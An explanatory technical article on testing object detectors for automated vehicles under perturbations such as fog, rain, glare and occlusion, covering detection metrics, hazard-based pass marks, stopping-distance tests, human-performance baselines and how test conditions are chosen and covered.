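# Evaluating object detectors for safety-critical use: testing under image perturbations and what a pass shows

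## What an object detector does and how its errors are counted

An object detector is a computer model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score. Self-driving vehicles and cars with driver assistance run detectors on their camera images many times a second. Fog, rain, snow, glare, darkness, blur, sensor noise and stickers put on road signs to cause errors all change those images. Before a vehicle may depend on a detector, its makers therefore test the detector on images with these changes. Each change is called a *perturbation*, which means any natural, simulated or deliberate change to a test image that leaves the objects in the scene where they were.

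When a detector passes a set of these tests, the result is about the boxes it predicts on stored images. To conclude anything from it about a vehicle moving through traffic takes a good deal more engineering and argument.

Any answer has to specify the conditions it covers. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines the ODD as the conditions a driving system is designed to operate in, including environment, geography, time of day and type of road. A shuttle bus might have an ODD of dry urban streets in daylight at up to 40 km/h. Guidance from the University of York calls for evidence that the vehicle drives safely inside its ODD, detects when it is outside it, and then hands over to a driver or reaches a safe state.

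A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, which centres on safety cases, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, 2026), so a detector's results on perturbed images can be only part of the evidence.

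### From camera frame to brake

For each frame from a forward-facing camera, most object detectors predict a large number of boxes, whatever the picture contains (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*). Each box has coordinates, scores for the possible classes and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many of the boxes overlap around the same object, and a step called *non-maximum suppression* removes the duplicates, usually by keeping the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group. The software then discards every box whose confidence falls below the *confidence threshold*, a fixed number that engineers choose rather than one the model learns. The rest of the vehicle receives only the remaining boxes.

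A single frame shows where objects are but not how they have moved, so the detector's boxes go to a tracker, which links detections over time. The tracker predicts where each known object should appear in the new frame, matches the new boxes to those predictions, and updates each object's position and speed. Common designs treat an object as real only after it has been detected in several frames, and they keep tracking a known object for several frames without a detection. Missing a pedestrian for one frame in the middle of a track may therefore have no effect. But if the detector misses the pedestrian in the first twenty frames, the tracker cannot fill the gap because it has no track yet.

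The planner predicts how the tracked objects will move and chooses a path and speed for the vehicle. It brakes if an object's predicted path conflicts with the vehicle's and steering cannot resolve the conflict. It can only plan around objects it has received. If the vehicle has radar or lidar, these may supply an object that the camera detector missed. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) points out that in a vehicle that relies on the camera alone, a detector that misses an object on a collision course also compromises the trajectory planner's output.

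### Counting errors in one image

Most perturbation tests stop at the detector's boxes. To score them, annotators first mark the true box around every object in each test image. Scoring software then has to decide whether a predicted box is close enough to a true one, and the usual yardstick is *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ area the two boxes cover together

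This is stricter than it looks. Suppose a cyclist's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size shifted 20 pixels to one side. The boxes overlap by 20 × 100 = 2,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,000 = 6,000 square pixels. The IoU is therefore 2,000 / 6,000, or about 0.33, even though the predicted box covers half of the true box.

A common rule accepts a predicted box if its class is right and its IoU with a true box is at least 0.5, with each true box available for one match. An accepted box is a true positive (TP). A predicted box without a match is a *false detection*, or false positive (FP), and a true object without an acceptable box is a *miss*, or false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

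- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of reported boxes that are right;
- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of true objects that the detector found.

The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Testers do not count true negatives because, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi note, any image has infinitely many places where a box should not be, so they often report false detections per image instead of a percentage.

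In an invented scene, five road users are in view: a pedestrian standing in the vehicle's lane 10 metres ahead, an oncoming car at 25 metres, a parked car at 30 metres, a cyclist at 40 metres, and a car driving away at 120 metres. The example treats all five as one class, "road user", so that the calculation needs only one list. The detector returns six boxes, listed here from most to least confident. In each row, the last two columns give the precision and recall if the software keeps that box and all those above it.

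| Box | Confidence | What is there | IoU | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | oncoming car, 25 m | 0.88 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | parked car, 30 m | 0.81 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | departing car, 120 m | 0.62 | correct | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | litter bin | 0 | false detection | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
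| 5 | 0.40 | pedestrian, 10 m | 0.70 | correct | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.30 | cyclist, 40 m | 0.33 | false detection | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

With the confidence threshold at 0.5, the detector keeps boxes 1 to 4. Three are correct and one is false. It misses two road users, the pedestrian and the cyclist. Precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60.

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 keeps all six boxes, and the pedestrian is now detected. The cyclist is still missed because box 6 is too far off to match. Box 6 also counts as a false detection, so one badly placed box produces two errors. With four correct detections, two false ones and one miss, precision is 0.67 and recall is 0.80. If the scoring rule required an IoU of only 0.3, box 6 would match, and recall would be 1.00 and precision 0.83. Whether 0.3 is too lenient depends on the manoeuvre, since a box over half the cyclist may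 be accurate enough for braking but not for overtaking.

*Average precision* (AP) condenses the whole table into one number. The recipe in Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, is to vary the confidence threshold, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve. Ceccarelli and Montecchi write this as a sum over the thresholds, in which each rise in recall carries the precision at that point as its weight:

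AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Recall rises by 0.2 at boxes 1, 2, 3 and 5, so AP = 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76. The litter bin lowers AP only by reducing the precision at box 5 to 0.8. With several classes, testers compute AP for each and take the mean, usually called mAP.

Benchmarks calculate AP in different ways, so an AP figure means little unless the reader knows which method produced it. An older method that samples the curve at eleven fixed recall values gives 0.78 for the same six boxes. The main score of COCO, a large public benchmark of everyday photographs, averages AP over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, as *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* describes.

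### What average precision leaves out

A second detector could return the same six boxes with two scores exchanged, giving the pedestrian 0.80 and the departing car 0.40. The order of correct and false boxes is unchanged, so AP is again 0.76, and precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5 are also unchanged. But at that threshold the first detector misses the pedestrian, while the second misses a car that is driving away and requires no braking. If the vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs a little over 4 metres to stop. To avoid the pedestrian, it must start braking within about 0.7 seconds, or some twenty frames at 30 frames a second.

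Scoring the classes separately does not solve this problem. The pedestrian in this image would gain weight as the only member of her class, but so would a lone pedestrian on a distant pavement, because an object's weight depends on how many objects of its class the test set contains. COCO also splits its scores by object area, with "small" meaning under 32 × 32 pixels. This separates near objects from far ones only roughly, since a distant lorry and a nearby dog can fill the same area.

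Several groups have proposed scores that weight objects by danger. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) includes a version of AP with inverse-distance weights, under which the pedestrian at 10 metres would count twelve times as much as the car at 120. Distance alone is a crude guide, because a parked car beside the vehicle would outweigh an oncoming one on a collision course. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for velocity, orientation, size and the harm a collision would cause.

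Ceccarelli and Montecchi work from the geometry of a possible collision. They treat the vehicle as stationary, give the other object its relative velocity, and compute its present distance, the closest distance it will reach and the time until it gets there. The standing pedestrian is 10 metres away and will be at 0 metres in 1.2 seconds. When they rescored nine detectors this way on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the best detectors by the usual ranking were no longer the preferable ones in several settings. The objection to AP can therefore change which detector a maker would buy. Their method assumes that everyone keeps moving at their current velocity, which a child at the kerb may not do.

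AP also does not depend on the confidence threshold the vehicle uses. Suppose fog halves every confidence score in the table and changes nothing else. The order of the boxes is the same, so AP is still 0.76. But the highest score is now 0.475, so a vehicle with a threshold of 0.5 receives no boxes and misses all five road users. Real fog does not affect scores so evenly, and in a test set that mixed clear and foggy images, the lower scores would probably change the ranking and therefore AP, though the definition of AP does not guarantee this.

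Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, level this criticism at most research on detection in bad weather, which reports AP or mAP and leaves the operating threshold unstated. They also stress that the two kinds of error differ in cost. A false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown, whereas a missed pedestrian can mean a collision, and a miss leaves no trace while the vehicle is running. (An emergency stop for a litter bin is not harmless either if a lorry is close behind.)

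Their method for choosing a threshold explicitly weighs misses against false detections. Let λ be the number of false detections one would accept to avoid one miss. The penalty for a threshold is then λ times the number of misses, plus the number of false detections. In the worked example, the penalty is 2λ + 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and λ + 2 at 0.25, so the lower threshold is better when λ is above 1. The same method applies to a single box. If the box is real with probability *p*, dropping it adds an average penalty of λ*p* and keeping it adds 1 − *p*, so the software should keep it whenever *p* is at least 1 ÷ (1 + λ). When λ is 9, the software should keep any box with at least a one-in-ten chance of being real. The right value of λ depends on the hazard, which AP does not take into account.

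The rule needs a true probability, and a raw confidence score is not one. Boxes with a score of 0.4 may contain real objects far more or far less than 40% of the time, so engineers have to measure the relation on labelled images. A good threshold for one model may also be wrong for another. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that the highest threshold at which a detector still finds every foreground pedestrian varied greatly, even between training runs of detectors with the same feature-extraction network. Some detectors missed foreground pedestrians even at a threshold of 0.01. A manufacturer that retrains a detector therefore has to choose the threshold again and recount the misses, even if AP has not changed.

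## Setting the pass mark from the hazard

A car that drives past a stop sign may hit crossing traffic, and a benchmark score does not measure how often that will happen. To set a meaningful pass mark, engineers decide how often the vehicle may make this error and work back to what the detector must achieve in each image. Hawkins (2025) works through these steps for stop signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. BSI published his example to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles.

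### From missed signs to a score

Safety engineers first determine how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles of driving. Hawkins does not specify the number, so suppose it is one. If the vehicle encounters 200 stop signs in that distance, it may miss at most 0.5% of them.

Each sign stays in view for many frames, so the system architect has to specify how many frames with a detection the vehicle needs before it can respond safely. Detection must also come early enough for a comfortable stop, which depends on the vehicle's maximum speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road. From these factors Hawkins derives three requirements:

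- The detector must find stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign on the path, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

The limit on false detections guards against needless stops. A sign's position matters because a vehicle staying on a motorway could brake abruptly for a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving it. The wording of the false-detection limit is ambiguous, so a detector could pass on one reading and fail on another. The limit presumably means that more than 99% of frames without a sign must be free of false detections, but it could also mean that only false detections with a confidence above 99% are unacceptable.

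Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. He reasons that this score reflects recall, precision and, through IoU, position. He adds that developers must justify the figure by showing that it satisfies the original requirements, which is hard to do. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, never finds the rest and makes no false detections has an average precision of 0.90. It passes, but its recall is five percentage points below the required 95%. To support the 95% requirement, testers need to count misses at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use.

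The robustness requirement is that the score stays at 0.90 or above in difficult conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the developers must have images of every viable one. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign on German roads. Even if these were spread evenly over classes and conditions, there would be less than one stop-sign image per combination. Heavy rain is too rare in the data, so the developers add synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare.

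People who took no part in development then assemble a separate set of images for verification. The set includes the extremes of each condition and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. In fog, the detector is meant to spot stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. Testers increase the artificial haze until the score falls below 0.90. The chosen model's score stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

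This result does not show how the model compares with a driver, because Hawkins reports no human score on the same images and does not convert the 0.5, a setting on the perturbation's own scale, to visibility in metres. If a model is too weak in thick fog, one of his options is to renegotiate the requirement so that the system has to work only up to a certain level of fog. The pass mark would then narrow the ODD, and the vehicle would need a way to recognise fog beyond that level.

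### How far ahead the vehicle must detect a sign

Hawkins does not give the speed or road surface behind the 80 metres. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, use a formula that makes both explicit. Stopping distance is the sum of two parts:

reaction distance = *s* × *r* ÷ 3.6

braking distance = *s*² ÷ (250 × *f*)

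Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyres and road. Both distances are in metres. At 30 mph (48.29 km/h), a vehicle travels 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction time. It travels another 12.4 metres while braking on dry asphalt with a friction of 0.75, for a total of 25.84 metres. On wet asphalt with a friction of 0.25, the braking distance triples to 37.3 metres and the total is 50.72 metres.

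The same formula gives these stopping distances at other speeds and for the most slippery surface in the paper's range, with a friction of 0.1:

| Speed | Dry (0.75) | Wet (0.25) | Very slippery (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 14.5 m | 25.5 m | 50.4 m |
| 30 mph | 25.8 m | 50.7 m | 106.7 m |
| 40 mph | 40.0 m | 84.2 m | 183.6 m |

An 80-metre zone is therefore ample at 30 mph in the wet but slightly too short at 40 mph. The dry figures assume hard braking, since a friction coefficient of 0.75 corresponds to a deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, although Vassilev and colleagues describe the result as a comfortable stop. At a gentler 3 metres per second squared, a car at 30 mph needs about 43 metres to stop on a dry road.

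Rain makes the problem worse from both sides, since the vehicle needs more distance to stop while the detector tends to find objects later.

### Testing detectors against the stopping distance

Vassilev and colleagues used the stopping distance as a test criterion. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph while five detectors processed its camera images. The detectors were YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR, all trained on the everyday photographs in the COCO dataset. At each distance the team averaged the five confidence scores for the stop sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero.

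A run counted as safe if the average confidence reached 0.75 while the car was still more than 25.55 metres away and then stayed at or above 0.75. The 25.55-metre threshold is slightly below the 25.84 metres calculated above. On a graph of average confidence against distance, the safe region is a rectangle in one corner, which the team calls the *safety quadrant*.

The first 972 runs combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion. Another 1,056 runs used more extreme weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and patches designed to mislead a detector. With a clear view in good weather, the average confidence exceeded 0.75 well before the stopping distance, and many other runs were also safe. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect of the weather settings, and denser fog lowered confidence at every degree of occlusion.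 Scores varied most in dense fog at night.

Occlusion alone could make a run fail. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign in clear daylight, average confidence was practically zero at 25.55 metres and reached 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. In a similar run with heavy rain and some cloud, it reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres. The ambulance thus caused most of the delay, and the rain shortened the detection range by only about two more metres.

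The study judged its rain runs against the dry-road stopping distance, although rain on a real road would add about 25 metres to it. Both ambulance runs fail against either distance, but a rainy run in which confidence reached 0.75 at 30 metres would count as safe even though the car needs 50.72 metres to stop in the rain.

The team also changed the contrast, texture and colour of the sign itself. In clear daylight, average confidence fell from about 0.65 at 34.55 metres to 0.15 at 31.55 metres, although the car was getting closer. The five detectors had similar scores at the low point, so their agreement did not show that they were right. With the altered sign in dense fog and under a low sun, average confidence at the stopping distance was 0.02.

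In two tests, a human driver took a real car towards the sign while a person stood partly in front of it. At 25 mph, all five detectors gave scores near zero until the car was closer to the sign than its stopping distance of 19 metres. At 10 mph, the average score was above 0.75 from about 28 to 12 metres, dropped to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. Vassilev and colleagues count this as unsafe because the vehicle might release its brakes during the drop. Whether it would depends on the tracker and planner, which they did not test.

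They list several limits of their study. It covers one class of object, CARLA's images are not photorealistic, and its weather effects are simplified. Its cameras also produce clear images at speeds where a real camera's images would blur. Because they tested every combination of conditions, they could include only a few levels of each, and the road tests allow only a qualitative comparison. The threshold of 0.75 is specific to this scenario.

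The study is also limited because it averages the scores of five detectors, while a vehicle acts on the output of its own detector. If four detectors score 0.90 and one scores zero, the average is 0.72 and the study does not count the sign as detected, though a vehicle with any of the four might well have stopped. The study is therefore better evidence of which conditions are hard for detectors than of whether a particular detector is good enough.

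### Human sight as the standard

Hawkins's comparison with a competent driver suggests that the pass mark could also be set by measuring how much degradation people can tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the rule that a change to an image should not affect the software's decisions if it does not affect people's.

The rule needs a severity scale that reflects human sight. Brightening an image makes objects harder to see if the image is already bright but easier to see if it is dark, so the brightness setting is a poor measure of severity. Hu and colleagues use *visual information fidelity*, an established measure of image quality that compares the changed image with the original. They define severity as 1 minus fidelity, so 0 means no visible loss and 1 means all visual information is gone.

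About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then said whether it showed a car. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each of eight kinds of change, the team sorted 1,000 altered images by severity. They then used a statistical test to find the severity at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. This tolerance was 0.84 for frost, 0.91 for Gaussian noise (random variation in pixel values) and 0.48 for colour jitter (random shifts in colour).

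Up to that severity, a model must be as accurate on altered images as on the originals. A second requirement, which can be tested without labelled images, is that the model's predictions stay the same. None of the 13 image classifiers in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some lost very little accuracy. ResNet50, for example, lost 0.45 percentage points under Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. A model passes only if its accuracy loss plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less, and for ResNet50 the sum is about 1.45 points. ResNet50 therefore failed to demonstrate compliance, but this result doesn't clearly show that noise harms it.

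The accuracy requirement also compares a model's performance on changed images only with its own performance on clear ones. In a small example in the paper, a model complies because it is right on a third of the images both before and after the change. A manufacturer would need a separate minimum for performance on clear images.

The 2022 study tested only whether a model could tell cars from other things. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) had already demonstrated the general approach on an object detector. *Reliability Requirements*, a supplement to later work, estimates human tolerance separately for the subtasks of detection, such as locating an object and classifying it. The measured limits depend on the kind of image. The tolerance for frost was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on a set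 of very small ones, so a manufacturer would need new human data for road scenes from its own camera. A driver also has several seconds to recognise a sign, so limits based on a 200-millisecond glance may be too lenient on the detector.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, which collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image change and found a wider gap between people and models than earlier benchmarks had. No network matched human accuracy over the full range of severity, and the gap was largest for blur, but the three best networks were more accurate than people under very strong Gaussian noise. Different types of noise affected people similarly but affected networks differently, so testers can reuse one human limit for several types of noise but still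 have to test the model on each type.

A more basic objection is that people and models fail on different images. Researchers measure this with *error consistency*, which compares the images two observers get right and wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) describes it as a test of whether the observers agree more than chance would produce. A value of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same images. For distorted images, *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) reports an average of 0.127 between models and people, compared with 0.361 between people of different age groups.

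Suppose two observers each get 10 out of 100 images wrong. They share about four of those errors at a consistency of 0.361 and about two at 0.127. At the lower value, a person would correctly identify about eight of the ten images that the model gets wrong. A detector could match the average driver's miss rate in fog and still miss pedestrians whom almost any driver would see.

The gap may be narrower for newer models, since *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike the usual training data, found consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45. All these figures come from image classification, and the overlap for detection in traffic could differ. Adding a second model may not help much, because *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that models tend to make similar judgements even when their training labels or underlying networks differ.

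Human tolerance of image perturbations is useful for choosing how severe a test should be, but it cannot replace a limit on missed detections based on the hazard.

### What an assessor should ask to see justified

A single detection rate is not enough for the whole distance zone. Hawkins's 95% is an average over all frames within 80 metres, and a car that slows down for a sign records many more frames close to it, where the sign is large and easy to detect. On a wet road at 30 mph, the car can stop at the sign only if the detector finds it from more than 50.72 metres away. A detector could miss the sign in most frames beyond that distance and still reach 95% overall. An assessor should therefore ask for detection rates by distance, with the speed and friction used to set each distance limit.

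Object classes need different limits because the vehicle has different ways of coping with a miss. A map may show a stop sign that the camera missed, but it cannot show a pedestrian. Grouping classes can also hide errors that change what the vehicle does, as merging stop signs with give-way signs would. In Hawkins's example, the developers merge rare warning signs for different animals into one class, which is reasonable if the vehicle responds to all of them in the same way.

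To relate the detector's score to the original hazard, the assessor needs the miss rate per sign as well as per frame, because a car records many frames of each sign. At 30 mph and 30 frames a second, it records about 65 between 80 and 50.72 metres from the sign. If each frame had an independent 95% chance of detection, the detector would almost never miss a sign in all of them. But successive frames look alike, and a detector may miss a sign behind a branch in every one. In the extreme case, it finds 95 signs out of 100 in every frame and the other five in none. This detector meets the 95% requirement but misses ten of the 200 signs in the earlier example, where the vehicle may miss only one.

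Finally, someone has to set λ, the number of false detections worth accepting to avoid one miss. Hawkins recommends a Pareto-optimal model, one for which no other candidate has fewer misses without more false detections, or fewer false detections without more misses. Several models usually qualify, and λ determines which one to choose.

The right value depends partly on the rest of the system. At 30 mph, driving 1,000 miles takes about 33 hours and produces 3.6 million frames. If the detector reported a stop sign that wasn't there in 1% of them, that would be 36,000 frames, so the car could not brake for every detection. It could check each one against a map or wait for several in a row. Waiting for ten frames takes a third of a second, during which the car travels 4.5 metres, so the detector must first find the sign from 4.5 metres farther away.

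## Choosing the conditions to test

A pass mark applies only to the conditions that testers include. The manufacturer therefore has to show where its list of conditions came from and why it left others out.

### Starting from the ODD

The first conditions to test come from the ODD. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. Scenery elements are fixed features such as junctions, signs and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include wind, rainfall, snowfall, airborne particles and light. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Testers can work through this vocabulary and write down at least one test condition for everything the ODD allows.

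ISO requires comparing the test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they cover. It also considers it important to test outside the ODD, to ensure that nobody misuses the system where it was not designed to work. A shuttle bus limited to dry streets would still need testing on wet roads, because a street sweeper can wet the road on a dry day. ISO calls the real conditions at the place of use the *target operational domain* and accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover all of them.

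An ODD mostly describes the vehicle's surroundings, so a list of test conditions based on it alone may omit a dirty lens or a distorting windscreen, although both change the image the detector receives.

### Triggering conditions

A detector can miss a pedestrian while every part of the vehicle works as designed. ISO (2022) addresses such hazards in ISO 21448, a standard on the *safety of the intended functionality*. They arise when a weakness in the system, such as poor detection of low-contrast objects, meets a *triggering condition* that exposes it, such as fog. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

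| | Known to the manufacturer | Unknown to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

If a detector performs well enough in fog, the manufacturer can argue that driving in fog belongs in Area 1. The result provides little evidence about Area 3, which contains the hazardous scenarios that nobody thought to test. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the automotive standards association ASAM, describes the manufacturer's task as proving that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones is sufficiently low.

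*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the steps in the standard. Engineers identify hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, including behaviour outside the ODD, and then search systematically for weaknesses and triggering conditions that could cause it. If necessary, they change the design and start again. They then test the known scenarios. The recommended methods for unknown scenarios include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests.

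ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats, so a manufacturer that takes its test conditions from this standard alone may leave out stickers and patches designed to mislead the detector.

### Finding hazards with guide words

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) takes a method for this systematic search from the chemical industry. In a *hazard and operability analysis* (HAZOP), experts divide a system into parts, list the parameters of each part and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" or "part of". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what harm could result.

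Zendel and colleagues traced light from its source through the air to the objects, then through the camera to the algorithm. They chose 52 parameters and 17 guide words to apply to them. Applying "no" to an object's texture gives an object with a uniform surface, and applying "less" to the camera's exposure gives an image too dark to show detail. "Part of" leads to an object partly hidden behind another, such as a person behind a parked car in a test of a pedestrian detector.

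The 884 combinations produced 947 entries, since one combination can have several meanings. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer vision experts took a year to complete the analysis.

The team then used the checklist to examine three public datasets for stereo matching, a technique that estimates depth from two camera images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task and 552 irrelevant. They could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone. The two indoor datasets contained 34 and 57 of the relevant hazards. KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, contained 76, or about 26%. Most of these hazards involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or occlusion. Many effects of the air, the sensor and multiple light sources were missing from all three datasets.

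To check that the entries described real difficulties, the team compared errors in the marked areas with errors in the whole images. For six stereo algorithms, the error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the whole-image rate. The KITTI results are less reliable because many of the same hazards also impaired the laser scanner that supplied the true distances.

The experiment supports the checklist as a source of difficult conditions for stereo matching, but not for object detection, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the selection for its own detector. The coverage figure is also generous, because a hazard counted as present if it appeared in just one image. Zendel and colleagues did not consider the list final, and it keeps growing. The later *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports more than 1,000 entries.

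### Disturbances in the sensor

Guide words cover everything from the light source to the algorithm. A more specialised method starts from the sensor and lists its *noise factors*, meaning anything that makes its output deviate from the ideal. Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella (2020), in *A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors*, group these factors into five types:

- variation between manufactured parts, such as a misaligned lens
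- change over time, such as ageing electronics
- usage, such as scratches and dirt
- environment, such as rain or low light
- interaction with other systems, such as electromagnetic interference.

Chan and colleagues first applied the method to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They simulated two disturbances on one scan of a road. Rain of 7 mm per hour distorted the shapes of nearby vehicles, and blocking five of the sensor's 32 lasers removed many of their points. With either disturbance alone, software could still group the remaining points into objects. With both, most objects were missing or unrecognisable, even at 5 to 10 metres. The team chose settings to maximise the effect on this scan, so the result shows that such interactions are possible but not how common they are.

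*Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2022) identified 30 noise factors for cameras. It tested neural networks on images with an obstructed lens, a distorting windscreen, and both together. The performance loss with both was not the sum of the two separate losses. A manufacturer that tests each condition only on its own therefore cannot calculate how the detector will perform when two occur at once.

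### Situation coverage

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to organise these combinations. It starts from the 30 camera factors and excludes those that affect only the timing of frames. Its table has 22 factors, each with two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, can be absent, low or high.

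A *situation* is one combination of states, and a coverage grid lists the feasible situations for one type of factor. The five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. Each row becomes part of a requirement. In one example, the detector must find pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away, in their correct position, under the conditions in that row. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the rows together to cover all the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. An assessor could then check for which rows the detector has passed a test.

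The expert judgements in this position paper are illustrative, and the team did not test a detector, so the paper provides no evidence that the method finds more failures than an ordinary list of test conditions.

The grids also miss interactions between factors of different types, because they combine factors only within a type. Lens obstruction belongs to "usage" and windscreen distortion to "system interaction", so no row contains the pair that Li and colleagues tested. Combining all five grids would include such pairs but produce 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 situations, or about 81 million. Rules about which states occur together do little to reduce this number, since they remove only 36 rows, all from the usage grid. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work. Rain and fog have no rows of their own, so a manufacturer would have to add them from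 the ODD.

### What 16 tests can cover

Testers who cannot run every combination of conditions often choose tests that include every pair of conditions at least once. Suppose they choose five factors with four levels each: road surface, height of the sun, the pedestrian's clothing, distance, and the share of the pedestrian that is hidden. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The table below covers every pair of levels from different factors in 16 tests, each with its own set of images. Each cell gives the clothing, distance and hidden share for one test.

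| Road | High sun | Medium sun | Low sun | Sun below horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | white, 10 m, 0% | bright, 40 m, 75% | grey, 60 m, 25% | black, 20 m, 50% |
| Damp | bright, 20 m, 25% | white, 60 m, 50% | black, 40 m, 0% | grey, 10 m, 75% |
| Wet | grey, 40 m, 50% | black, 10 m, 25% | white, 20 m, 75% | bright, 60 m, 0% |
| Snow | black, 60 m, 75% | grey, 20 m, 0% | bright, 10 m, 50% | white, 40 m, 25% |

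Now suppose the detector fails only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the pedestrian wears black. Glare from the road might make the camera shorten its exposure so much that a dark figure blends into the kerb. The table includes every pair of these conditions but never all three together. The pedestrian on a wet road under a low sun wears white, while pedestrians in black appear on a wet road under a medium sun and on a damp road under a low sun. The detector can therefore pass all 16 tests and still miss a pedestrian in black on a wet road under a low sun.

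Three factors with four levels each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, so 16 tests leave at least 48 of them, or three quarters, untested, whichever three factors the assessor picks. Covering all 64 takes at least 64 tests, and for five factors there is a design of exactly that size that covers every combination of any three. Those 64 tests would still include at most 64 of the 256 combinations of any four factors.

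A failed test in such a design also needs follow-up. The only test with a wet road and a low sun has a pedestrian who is 75% hidden, so a miss there may have nothing to do with the road or the sun. Engineers can vary one factor at a time to find the cause. If they already suspect that a combination of three factors is dangerous, they can add it as a seventeenth test.

### How severe the conditions should be

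Testers need to justify the levels they choose. Hawkins gave no visibility in metres for his haze level of 0.5, so a pass at that level is hard to compare with an ODD's visibility limit. A pass at "rain level 3" is just as hard to compare with an ODD that permits rain up to 10 mm per hour. For darkness, testers can measure the light in lux. The tests should run from clear conditions to somewhat beyond the ODD's limit, so that they also show whether performance drops just outside it.

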